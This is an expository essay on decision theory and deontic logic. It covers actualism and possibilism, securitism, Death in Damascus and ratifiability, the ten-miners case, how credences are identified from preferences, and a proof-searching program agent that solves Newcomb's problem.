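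The main objection to actualism is that it lets people's own vices excuse them. A conscientious colleague with the same invitation would have to accept it, but the professor gets out of the work because he is lazy. A more disturbing example is a murderer who could refrain from killing anyone both today and tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, but otherwise he will kill ten people tomorrow. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today.

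Possibilism can also be lenient. Tonight Andy can either play video games or read a philosopher's case for giving to charity, which he would find tedious. He could give away his spare money tomorrow in either case, but he will do so only if he reads. If playing and then donating would be just as good as reading and then donating, possibilists must allow him to play, even though he will then keep the money.

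I think the murderer's case is so disturbing partly because "he ought to kill one person" sounds like permission. As a prediction combined with a ranking, it means only that one death is better than ten and that he will cause one or the other. He would still be to blame for a murder he could easily have avoided. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, separate these ideas with two kinds of "ought". In their view, the professor has a moral obligation to accept and write, but in the practical sense he ought to decline if he can't now ensure that he will write. The practical "ought" is meant to guide his choice, and it is closer to the "should" of decision theory.

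### Ought to do both, ought to do each

Jackson and Pargetter deny that someone who ought to do two things together always ought to do each of them. If you ought to open the window and shut the door, it does seem to follow that you ought to open the window. But of the professor's possible courses of action, accepting and writing is best, so he ought to accept *and* write. Yet when the choice is between accepting and declining, he ought to decline, so it isn't true that he ought to accept.

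He can't both decline and accept, but Jackson and Pargetter have a clever argument, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason would no longer hold, so it would no longer be true that he ought to decline.

The answer fails if he is only very *likely* not to write. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he will. Accepting is then worth 0.5, so he ought to decline. If he accepts anyway and does write the review, he still ought to have declined, because he was very unlikely to write it when he accepted. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* concludes that he could never have been obliged to "accept and write" as a single act. Reasons can guide him when he answers the invitation, and again when he sits down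 to work, but he can't perform the whole sequence now.

Smith found a related problem that involves only one moment. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes illegally, and she isn't going to speed up.

| | Doesn't speed up | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 10 | −100 (hits the truck) |
| Changes lanes | 4 (what she will do) | 6 |

Suppose the driver would still change lanes if she sped up, and would still not speed up if she stayed in her lane. Speeding up would then raise the value from 4 to 6, and staying in her lane would raise it from 4 to 10. So she ought to speed up and she ought to stay in her lane, but if she did both, she would hit the truck.

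Smith's remedy is to compare only complete descriptions of what Jones might do at that moment. Jones should then choose the combination worth 10 from the four in the table. How she is going to use the accelerator doesn't excuse how she steers, because she controls both now. This is much like Schwarz's Maximality condition, which excludes "close my eyes" as an option when "close my eyes intentionally" is one.

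Cariani argues in *Consequence and Contrast in Deontic Semantics* that if actualists who keep the incomplete options reject the inference from "ought A" and "ought B" to "ought A and B", they also lose the inference to "ought A *or* B". Suppose a patient is taking two drugs. Taking both is worth 5, taking only one is worth 0, and taking neither is worth 10. If she stopped either drug, she would carry on with the other. So she ought to take the first, since 5 is better than 0, and she ought to take the second for the same reason. But it isn't true that she ought to take at least one of them, because taking neither would be better.

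### What the agent can secure now

Douglas Portmore extends Smith's remedy from a single moment to an agent's whole future. In his view, *securitism*, an option is a course of action that the agent would carry out if she now had certain intentions and attitudes that are reasonable and that she is capable of having. The requirement that they be reasonable matters if, for example, someone could be sure of eating a healthy dinner tonight only by believing, absurdly, that his life depended on it. Since he has no duty to believe that, he has no duty now to eat the healthy dinner later.

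Whether the professor should accept now depends on why he wouldn't write the review.

| | Actualism | Possibilism | Securitism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention he could form today would get the review written | decline | accept | decline |
| A firm intention today would get it written, but if he accepted, he would do so intending not to write | decline | accept | accept |

The actualist here compares only "accept" with "decline". In the first case, the professor can predict what his later self will do but can't yet control it. In the second, he can't use his bad intention as an excuse, because he could replace it now. This distinction between what he can control now and what he can only predict seems right for someone deciding what to do today.

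But it doesn't remove the complaint about vices. If the professor is so lazy that no resolution made today would last, he still gets out of the work. The same problem arises with a murderer who can't now ensure that he will kill nobody tomorrow.

Cohen and Timmerman raise a different objection, about obligations that are bound to be reversed. Alice is invited to her former partner's wedding. Going and staying sober would be worth 20, but she would drink there whatever she decides today, and going and drinking would be worth −20. If she declines, she can spend the evening on research, worth 15, or on video games, worth 5, but she would play the games whatever she decides today.

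Since 5 is better than −20, securitism implies that Alice ought today to decline, and that as of today she ought to play video games that evening. But once she is home, she can secure an evening of research, so she ought to do research. Alice can foresee that her obligation will change even if she does everything right in the meantime. Cohen and Timmerman think this makes the earlier obligation useless as a guide. They add that a fully rational Alice couldn't even decide today to play the games, because she would know that she would later have decisive reason not to.

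They are right that it is strange to be obliged to "play video games that evening". But Alice only has to decide about the invitation today. She can treat the games as a prediction and decide about the evening once she can. That fits the argument that people can't act on a whole sequence at once, though it means giving up Portmore's claim that we should assess whole courses of action first.

Portmore's account may also rely on the notion it is meant to explain. In *Opting for the Best* (2019), he holds that an agent's options are what she has *rational control* over, which depends on her capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them. Kahn, reviewing the book, worries that we then have to ask whether using that capacity properly was itself an option for her. The conditional analysis of ability had the same problem when it had to specify which desires a phobic person could have.

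### Predicting the present choice

The professor's credence r is about something he will do later. It is more controversial whether he should also have a credence that he is about to accept. Levi, who says that "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Spohn both hold that he shouldn't.

One argument for their thesis starts from the usual way to measure credences, which is to see what bets someone will accept. Suppose we offer the professor a bet that costs him £90 and pays £100 if he declines. He can win by declining, so his response to the bet shows how much he minds declining, but not how likely he thought he was to decline before we offered it.

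Levi also argues that self-prediction would leave nothing to deliberate about. If an agent is certain that she will choose rationally, and she has worked out which act is best, she can be certain that she won't perform the others. Levi thinks an act is no longer open to her once she is certain that she won't perform it. Her list would shrink to a single act, and the advice to choose the best one would be empty. (An agent that can prove what it will do faces a sharper form of this problem.)

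Joyce replied in 2002 that the betting argument shows only that bets are a poor way to measure these credences, not that the credences don't exist. A thermometer that warms the water it measures doesn't show that the water had no temperature. He also thinks beliefs about one's own choices are special because they can make themselves true. As an agent makes up her mind to accept, she becomes confident that she will, and her intention justifies that confidence. She doesn't have to match it to earlier evidence about her habits. Her prediction doesn't rule out her other options, since she can change it by changing her mind.

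The dispute affects what evidential decision theory recommends. Some philosophers say that a deliberating agent should treat her act as providing no evidence about the past. Schwarz points out in *Posts on: Decision Theory* that, if they are right, even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because choosing one box would no longer be evidence that the opaque box is full.

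Joyce seems to me to have the better argument on whether agents can have credences about their own choices. People do have expectations about what they are about to choose, and a friend who is watching can have them too. But in some decisions, an agent who uses these credences gets no stable advice.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known case is the original version of the meeting with Death, which Gibbard and Harper described in 1978. Death has again written down in advance where he will look for the agent, but this time she can't buy a coin toss. She can only stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which would take a tiring night of travel.

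Let survival be worth 100 and the cost of fleeing be 1, and suppose Death's predictions are perfect. If p is her credence that she will stay, it is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Causal decision theory then gives these values:

- Stay: 100 × (1 − p)
- Flee: 100 × p − 1

| Credence that she will stay | Stay | Flee | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 89 | flee |
| 0.505 | 49.5 | 49.5 | tie |
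| 0.1 | 90 | 9 | stay |

If she expects to stay, she should flee. But as she becomes inclined to flee, p falls, and once it is below 0.505 she should stay. So either choice looks like a mistake once she has settled on it.

Levi and Spohn's thesis would remove p from the calculation. She would still need a credence about where Death is, but she couldn't derive it from p. If she set it at 0.5, staying would be worth 50 and fleeing 49, so she should stay, and this advice wouldn't change as she made up her mind. But she would have to ignore the most relevant thing she knows, which is that Death will be waiting wherever she goes.

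Another response is to let her act on whatever credence she has when the time comes. This gives an answer, but it implies that two people with the same values and the same information about Death should do different things if one happens to expect to stay and the other to flee. Each will also regret her choice as soon as she has made it.

Many causal decision theorists therefore add a condition called *ratifiability*. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the assumption that the agent has chosen it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable here. Assuming she has chosen to stay, p is 1, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth 99. Assuming she has chosen to flee, p is 0, so fleeing is worth −1 and staying is worth 100.

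For cases like this, Schwarz has suggested that the agent should remain undecided, in a state where she prefers neither act to her indecision. Here that means a credence of 0.505 in staying. Under Joyce's proposal for Simone's bet on the past, the agent keeps revising her credences until her options tie, which here also happens at 0.505, and she may then do either. But Schwarz also reports decision problems in which no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable, and he isn't sure what to say about them.

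Even when the tie exists, causal decision theory's valuations are odd. At p = 0.505, it values both acts at 49.5, although the agent knows that she will get 0 if she stays and −1 if she flees. The oddity is more striking if fleeing lowers her utility by 60 instead of 1. The tie then comes at p = 0.8, so she should end up with a credence of 0.2 that she will make an exhausting journey that cannot save her.

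Kocurek explains that evidential and functional decision theory both avoid the instability. They assign 0 to staying in Damascus and −1 to going to Aleppo, so they recommend staying. Most people give the same answer, because the agent will die either way and may as well spend the evening quietly. A causal decision theorist can reply that if the agent is in fact going to stay, Death is in Damascus, and she would survive by going to Aleppo. That is true on the causal reading of "would", but she can't use it, because if she acted on it, Death would turn out to have written "Aleppo".

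Another of Schwarz's cases shows that an agent's prediction of what she would do can also make the value of an act differ from the value of a plan. A door on the left leads to a transparent box containing $7. A door on the right leads to two opaque boxes, one black and one white. A psychologist has worked out which of these two the agent *would* take if she went through the right-hand door, and has put $10 in that one and nothing in the other.

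Suppose the agent has no idea which box she would take. The plan to go right and take the black box is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, and so is the plan to go right and take the white box. Going left is worth $7, so it is the best plan. But if she went right, she would take whichever box the psychologist had foreseen and get $10, so going right is better than going left as a single act. With Professor Procrastinate, the best plan began with an act that was worse than its alternative, while here no plan that includes the better first act is worth choosing in advance.

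### Why would she do that?

If we suppose that an agent does something she has every reason not to do, should we also suppose that she has different motives? Schwarz raises this question in *Why would you do that?* (2019). Causal decision theorists need an answer because the value of an act depends on what else would be true if she performed it.

Suppose a woman who is afraid of heights stays away from a cliff edge. Staying back is worth 0, standing at the edge in terror is worth −20, and standing there unafraid is worth 5. If she had gone to the edge for good reasons, she presumably wouldn't have been afraid. So if we evaluate going by imagining her with the motives that would have led her there, going is worth 5, and she should go. This is clearly wrong, because she can't get rid of her fear by deciding to walk to the edge.

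The same supposition would change the advice for Professor Procrastinate. Accepting would make sense only if he believed he would write the review, and that belief would be well founded only if he cared more about his duties than he does. He *would* then write it, so accepting would be worth 10. The actualist's method would give the possibilist's answer, simply because we had imagined him as more dutiful than he is.

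Changing an agent's motives to fit the act also raises a more general problem. Whatever she did would then have the highest expected utility by her own standards, yet people can surely choose acts that do not.

Alternatively, we can suppose that her motives stay the same. The woman then walks towards the edge, perhaps because of a glitch in her brain, even though everything she wants and believes counts against it. She would probably turn round at once, wonder why she had done it, and see a doctor. But when we ask how good it would be to go to the edge, we don't want to know the cost of a medical appointment. Schwarz adds that giving each possibility some chance would only combine their problems.

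Pearl's surgery keeps the agent's motives fixed, since it sets the action and leaves its causes alone. If the action we set is the whole walk and a minute at the edge, surgery can also stop her from turning round, much as Koon's options cover everything the agent does over a short interval. That gives roughly the right value of −20. It doesn't settle what she would be thinking during that minute, which could matter if, for example, she cared a lot about being sane.

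A commenter on the post suggests keeping more things fixed, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. "If I had worn a pink shirt today, Bob wouldn't have noticed" can be true if Bob ignores clothes, because we naturally imagine that the shirt was pink all day. If we imagined it suddenly turning pink in front of him, he would certainly notice. In the same way, the commenter proposes, we can suppose that the woman's beliefs and desires don't change when she chooses, and that whatever reason she has for going continues to motivate her until she gets there. In that case, she is frightened but doesn't turn back.

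This works if she has some reason to go, such as the view, and her fear outweighs it. Schwarz asks what happens if she has no reason at all. Someone might stop her on the way and ask where she was going and why. Either she would notice that she was making a bizarre mistake, which ought to trouble her, or she would have lost the ability to reflect on what she was doing.

His own definition of "can" makes the problem harder to avoid. He counts going to the edge as available to her if some possible change in her beliefs and desires would lead her to decide on it. But when she works out how good going there would be, she has to assume the fear she actually has.

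## "Should" and the separation of value from prediction

Suppose an agent has listed her options and predicted what each would lead to, keeping her fears and motives as they are. On the simplest view, "should" then only marks the option with the highest value, as when the walker compared 5 with 4 and reached for her umbrella.

If that is right, people who disagree about what someone should do must disagree about the person's options, what would happen, or how good it would be. Salamon applies this to Newcomb's problem, assuming that the agent, Joe, wants as much money as possible. Both sides agree on his options and payoffs, so she concludes that they disagree about which counterfactuals to use.

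### Agreeing on "would" and disagreeing on "should"

Two people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about what to do because they want different things. They can also disagree when their values are the same, if they combine predictions and values by different rules. On the walker's second set of utilities, taking the umbrella was worth 4 in any weather, while leaving it was worth 2 in rain and 8 otherwise, which averaged 4.4. Someone who accepts the walker's predictions and utilities but judges each option by its worst outcome would take the umbrella, because 4 is more than 2.

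An expected-utility theorist can reply that a cautious person's utilities already include her caution, since we measure them by asking which gambles she would accept. If she insists on the umbrella, being dry and encumbered must be worth more than 4.4 to her. But this way of measuring utilities assumes that she values gambles by their average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite values, goods that can't be compared, and imprecise probabilities.

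In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about which facts should guide Joe's choice. Both can accept that his choice won't change what is in the box, and that 99% of people who take one box find a million in it. Both also take averages, so a different rule for combining the numbers doesn't explain their dispute.

Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* illustrates this with Jack, who can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, so in one sense, if he hired it, he would be immensely rich. We can accept this and still deny that it gives him any reason to hire the limousine.

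Salamon's wording allows for this, since she describes the dispute as one about which sort of counterfactuals we *should* consider. That seems right for Newcomb's problem, but it explains one "should" with another. She hopes to make progress by asking which counterfactuals a designer would build into Joe, and she accepts that the designer would need counterfactuals of her own to compare the designs.

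### Ten miners

What an agent should do also depends on whose information we use. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and we think the two are equally likely. Flood water is coming. We have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If we block neither, the water will divide and drown only the miner lowest down.

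| | Miners in A (0.5) | Miners in B (0.5) | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

We ought to block neither shaft, yet someone who knew all the facts would block the one the miners are in. Philosophers therefore often distinguish what an agent *objectively* ought to do, which is the best option given all the facts, from what it *subjectively* ought to do, which is the best option given what it knows.

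The objective "ought" is little use to someone who has to decide. G. E. Moore suggested that we can be justified in thinking we ought to do something if it is *probably* best given the facts. But we know for certain that blocking neither shaft isn't the best option given the facts, and we should still do it. Allan Gibbard's explanation is that objective "oughts" depend only on the order of the outcomes, not on the distances between them. Those distances mattered for the walker too. If blocking neither shaft saved four miners instead of nine, its outcome would still fall between the best and the worst, but we should block one of the shafts.

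The subjective reading of "ought" does not easily account for advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in A tells us, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to be contradicting us, but if "ought" always refers to the agent's own information, what he says is false. A defender of the subjective view can reply that the advice becomes true because it gives us new information. This reply fails if we have reason to distrust the adviser, because we then learn nothing about where the miners are.

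Two senses of "ought" aren't enough either. Kolodny and MacFarlane add an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than we do about water. He can see that if we block neither shaft, the first rush of water will bring down a clay wall, which will seal off A, so B will flood. If we block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide evenly.

| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved |
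|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 10 | 0 | 5 |

He tells us to block A, which is the best option given his information. It isn't the best given ours, nor is it the best given all the facts, since one of the other two options would save everyone. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2025) treats "ought" more generally as relative to whatever information is relevant when someone uses the word. This fits well with the expected-utility formula, which needs a set of credences but doesn't specify whose. An adviser can use his own, while an agent deciding alone has only hers.

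The miners case also raises a puzzle about "if". It seems true that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and that if they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by rejecting *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from "P" and "if P, then Q". Caso also rejects it, but with a more conventional account of what the sentences mean. Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that we can solve the puzzle and keep the rule.

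To evaluate a conditional that begins "If the miners are in A", we recalculate with a credence of 1 that they are there, and blocking A then saves ten. But the miners can be in A while our credence stays at 0.5, and blocking A becomes the best option only when that credence rises above 0.9.

### Deriving "ought" from a model of the actions

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents a logic that derives, in four steps, what an agent ought to do from a model of its available actions.

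1. List the possible worlds and give each a number for how desirable it is.
2. For each action, keep only the worlds that could result from it.
3. Average the values of the remaining worlds that the agent can't tell apart.
4. The agent ought to take an action if no other available action has a higher average.

The miners' case has six worlds, because the miners may be in either of two shafts, and ten, nine or none of them may survive.

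| Action | Worlds it keeps | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | in A and 10 saved; in B and 0 saved | 5 |
| Block B | in A and 0 saved; in B and 10 saved | 5 |
| Block neither | in A and 9 saved; in B and 9 saved | 9 |

The logic therefore proves that the agent ought to block neither. But whoever builds the model has to supply the middle column, which already contains every prediction about what would happen. The logic derives "should" from "could", "would" and a set of values, all of which it takes as given.

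For now, the logic treats all worlds as equally likely and assumes that all agents share the same values. If we were 95% confident that the miners were in A, blocking A would save 9.5 miners on average and we should do it, but the model above would still rank blocking neither as best. Cignarale plans to add probabilities.

Ties are more awkward, because if two actions share the highest average, the logic implies that the agent ought to do each of them, even if she can't do both. McCarthy's rule for "should" doesn't apply to ties, since it requires every alternative to be worse. It seems more natural to say that she *may* do either. Cignarale replies that conflicting obligations are expected in logics of this kind.

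In Cignarale's second example, Alice is choosing between two drugs for a patient. One works almost every time but is useless for people with a certain allergy, and the other works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug's average value for her is 50 and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. If Alice knew too, the first drug would be worth 0 and she ought to give the second. One can prove in the logic that Bethany ought to tell Alice, on the condition that Alice will then know about the allergy and ought to give the second drug.

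Without that condition, Bethany's averages make telling Alice and keeping quiet both worth 20, because in either case the model keeps one world where Alice gives the useless drug and one where she gives the other drug. If the model also predicted that Alice would do what she ought, telling her would be worth 40 and keeping quiet would be worth 0. As with Professor Procrastinate, the recommendation depends on a prediction about what someone would later choose.

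### What the agent's information would have to settle

So far, every option has been something the agent can do. Many philosophers think this restriction is part of what "ought" means, which they express as "'ought' implies 'can'". Blumberg (2024), in *Inability and Permission*, gives an example that supports the principle. It would be wonderful if someone could end all suffering by snapping her fingers, but it sounds absurd to say that she ought to. The principle has many critics, and its supporters disagree about whether it applies to the objective or the subjective "ought".

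Blumberg argues that "may" doesn't imply "can". If Ann is on a ship with one lifesaver and two people have fallen overboard, she can save only one, but it would be odd to tell her that she isn't permitted to save both. Blumberg suggests that whether she may do something depends on how good things would be if she did it, compared with the best outcome she can bring about. On this view, we can't define "may" as "is at least tied for best among the options available to the agent", because "may" also applies to acts that aren't available.

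Schwarz shows that "'ought' implies 'can'" is hard to combine with judging people by their own information. An agent's *perspective* is roughly whatever is accessible to her. The puzzle has three premises:

1. If two agents have the same perspective, they ought to do the same thing, judged from that perspective.
2. If an agent ought to do something, she can do it.
3. If an agent's perspective settles that she can do something, her evidence guarantees that she can.

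Together these imply that an agent's evidence must guarantee that she can do whatever she ought to do. But people are often unsure what they can do. The problem gets worse if "ought" also implies that she can't do anything better, since her evidence would have to guarantee this too.

Schwarz tests the premises on a case from Frank Jackson that has the same structure as the miners case. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. She ought to give him A. Now suppose that someone has secretly thrown away drug A and put the lethal drug in its packet. Jill's perspective is the same, but she can no longer give drug A.

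We could reject the first premise and say that what Jill ought to do has changed, but we judged her by her perspective in order to ignore facts hidden from her. We could instead reject the second premise, as some philosophers do, and say that she still ought to give drug A. Schwarz objects that the principle would then have to fail quite generally. If we know that a lost hiker's phone is dead, it is absurd to insist that he ought to consult the map on it.

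Schwarz prefers to redescribe the option and say that Jill ought to give the drug in the packet marked A, which she can do in both cases. But the packet might be empty, and avoiding every such risk leads back to options like Pollock's attempts and Hedden's decisions, which Schwarz here calls *willings*. In ordinary conversation, we ignore far-fetched possibilities, so we can say that Jill ought to give drug A. But we can't ignore a possibility that is actually the case, so this doesn't make the sentence true when someone has switched the drugs.

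A demon or an unnoticed phobia might stop agents from willing something, so we still have to explain how they could always know what they can will. Schwarz's answer relies on the tags he gave his robot for its motor commands. Doubting whether a tag is available would do the robot little good. If it suspected that a demon would block its choice, it could consider *trying* to choose, but the demon might block that too. Its designer can therefore have it assume that every tag is available. Schwarz adds that willings are fictions, since all that really happens is that a signal goes down a wire and the robot updates its database.

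This seems to explain the puzzle better than it solves it. The robot is certain about its options because of its design, and no evidence supports that certainty.

### Reading predictions and values off choices

If "should" depends on an agent's information, we need to know which of the numbers behind her choices are predictions and which are values. Suppose we can only watch her bet. Each bet gives her one prize if it rains, worth x to her, and another if it stays dry, worth y. If her credence in each is 0.5, the bet is worth 0.5x + 0.5y. A second agent has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Compared with the first agent, she values any prize 0.625 times as much if it rains and 2.5 times as much if it stays dry. For her, the same bet is worth

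0.8 × 0.625x + 0.2 × 2.5y = 0.5x + 0.5y

Both agents assign the same value to every bet, so they rank all bets in the same order. We can infer only the product of credence and utility from their choices, because we can always raise one and lower the other to keep the product the same.

Watching them learn doesn't help by itself. Suppose both see a dark cloud that they think is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. The first agent's credence in rain rises to 0.75 and the second's to about 0.92, but the weight of rain relative to dry weather triples in both of their sums, so the two agents still rank every bet in the same order as each other.

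Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives a more realistic example. A man is paralysed, and his wife's credence that he will recover within a year is 0.1. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If she would value it nine times as much, a dollar paid only if he recovers is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to her, and a dollar paid only if he doesn't is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. She is indifferent between the two, so someone who assumed that she valued money equally either way would conclude that her credence was 0.5.

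Savage rules out such alternatives by assuming that an outcome is equally good in every state. One of his axioms, State Neutrality, requires that if an agent prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it when she learns which state is actual. Another requires that if she would rather stake one prize on rain than on dry weather, she would do the same with any other prize. He then infers which event she thinks is more likely from which one she would rather stake a prize on. The second bettor values the same prize four times as much in dry weather as in rain, which Savage's representation doesn't allow, so only credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are left.

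But the axioms are about preferences, and the two bettors have the same preferences, so if one satisfies the axioms, the other does too. For this reason, *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the assumption of state-independent utilities arbitrary and untestable, even for agents who satisfy the axiom. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann both noted that Savage's unique credences depend on this assumption. Savage told Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until someone found something better.

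Describing outcomes in more detail makes State Neutrality more plausible, but it also gives the agent more impossible acts to rank. For example, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one of the acts Savage requires would then produce lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

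Some theorists think the distinction doesn't matter, because either set of numbers predicts the same choices. Tsakas replies that we often want to know people's beliefs for other reasons, as when an investor asks a property expert about house prices. The distinction would also matter to an adviser. If the wife's credence is 0.5, a doctor may be able to correct it, but if she values money more when her husband is well, she has made no mistake.

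Tsakas proposes asking her about something else. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial, and his wife learns only that he has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so her bets on that question reveal her credences in the usual way. Say her credence that he took the placebo is 0.2 if he recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't. These have to average 0.5, so if r is her credence that he will recover during the trial,

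0.2r + 0.6 × (1 − r) = 0.5

and r is 0.25. Her credence that he will recover *given the placebo* is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1. Since the placebo does nothing, this is also her credence without the trial. The method still assumes something about her values, for example that the drug has no side effects she would mind. But we can choose the extra question after finding out what she cares about, which makes the assumption easier to defend.

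Jeffrey's theory doesn't need Savage's impossible acts, but it leaves even more undetermined. Ethan Bolker proved that preferences that satisfy its axioms fit some pair of credences P and desirabilities V, though usually not just one pair. If we set the desirability of a certain truth at 0, we can replace P and V with

P′ = P × (1 + λV) and V′ = V × (1 + λ) / (1 + λV)

for a range of values of λ. The table shows an example with λ = 1, in which the agent cares only about the weather.

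| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Rain | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.36 | −1.33 |

V′ rises whenever V does, so both pairs rank all propositions in the same order of preference. But rain is more likely than sunshine on the first pair and less likely on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable, because Jeffrey's theory covers infinitely many propositions, and two sets of credences that ordered all of them by likelihood in the same way would be identical.

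The credences become unique if the agent's preferences have no upper or lower limit. Otherwise, the theory needs more information to determine them. Joyce adds the agent's judgements about which of two things is more likely, while Richard Bradley adds her preferences about conditional statements. Joyce doesn't think it is a defect that preferences can leave credences undetermined, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to reveal exactly what someone believes.

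Even Savage's result picks out unique credences only if we assume the agent maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can also describe such an agent as having degrees of belief that break the rules of probability and choosing by a different rule. For example, we could replace each credence p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, so that the walker's 0.6 and 0.4 become 6.4 and 4.6. If she multiplies each utility by b − 1 and adds the results, taking the umbrella scores 45 and leaving it scores 36. These are nine times the original 5 and 4, so her choices never change.

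People usually prefer the ordinary description because it seems to explain her choices best. Looking inside the agent might show which description is correct if the agent stored its goals and its information about the world, as Schwarz's robot does. But a could/would/should algorithm needs only one number for each action, and it may keep no separate record of the credences and utilities behind that number.

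## An agent that works out its options by proof

Salamon's definition leaves open where an agent's numbers come from. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a program that deduces them from its own code and the code of its world. The program compares several actions even though its code allows only one.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev's world is a deterministic program, `world()`, that returns a number, the agent's utility. The agent is another deterministic program, `agent()`, that returns a number standing for an action. The agent can read the code of both, so nothing is random or hidden from it. In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both:

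```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return box1 + box2
    return box2
```

This program runs the agent twice. The first run is the predictor's forecast, which is always correct in this setup, and the second is the agent's actual choice.

The agent decides as follows:

1. Search for proofs, up to a fixed maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U".
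2. Find the proven statement with the largest U.
3. Return the A in that statement.

The agent's proofs use a *formal system*, a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step. A common choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do.

Two short proofs are enough for the agent to choose. The first shows that if `agent()` returns 1, `box2` is 1,000,000 and the world returns 1,000,000. The second shows that if `agent()` returns 2, `box2` is 0 and the world returns 1,000. Neither proof depends on how the agent works inside. The first payoff is larger, so the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

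The program therefore has all three of Salamon's labels. The "if" clauses list what it could do, the "then" clauses give what would happen, and the largest U identifies what it should do. A planner also uses search to determine what is reachable, but a programmer has to tell it what each action does, whereas Slepnev's agent derives this from the code.

One reader suggested the simpler method of running the world with `agent()` replaced by 1, then by 2, and choosing whichever gives the better result. Slepnev agreed that his search adds little when the world calls `agent()` directly. It adds more in an example from Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), where the predictor runs `agent2()`, which has different code from `agent()` but always gives the same output. If the agent substitutes 1 and 2 only where its own name appears, the prediction doesn't change and taking both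 boxes looks $1,000 better, as in causal decision theory. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two programs always agree, and then it derives the same payoffs as before, 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both.

This means nobody has to mark a node as the agent's choice or draw logical arrows to its copies. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantage with a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Their agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff being considered. It finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the copy always does the same as the agent. It then finds a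 proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

### Why the false "if" clauses do no harm

Functional decision theory needs counterpossibles to suppose that a procedure gives a different output. Slepnev's agent uses only the ordinary "if" of mathematical logic, where "if P, then Q" means "P is false or Q is true", so any statement with a false "if" clause is true. The agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1, so "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 1,000" is true, and so is "if the agent returns 2, the world returns a billion".

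Believing the second statement would be disastrous, because the agent would then take both boxes. But the agent acts only on statements it can prove, and it cannot prove that one. Suppose it did find a proof of some second payoff for action 2, such as a billion.

1. It can also prove that action 2 yields 1,000.
2. The world cannot return both numbers, so the two proofs together show that the agent does not return 2.
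3. Once the agent has proved this, it can prove that action 2 yields any number at all, including numbers larger than 1,000,000.
4. It therefore returns 2, to get the largest payoff it has found.
5. But it proved in step 2 that it does not return 2, so the formal system has proved something false.

A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. If the agent's system is sound, the agent can never find a second payoff for action 2, and the same argument applies to action 1. (The length limit must leave room for the extra steps.) For this agent, the system only needs to be *consistent*, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The agent's search is finite, so the system could prove what the agent returns by tracing the whole search. If the agent returns 2 and the system had proved that it does not, the system would contradict itself.

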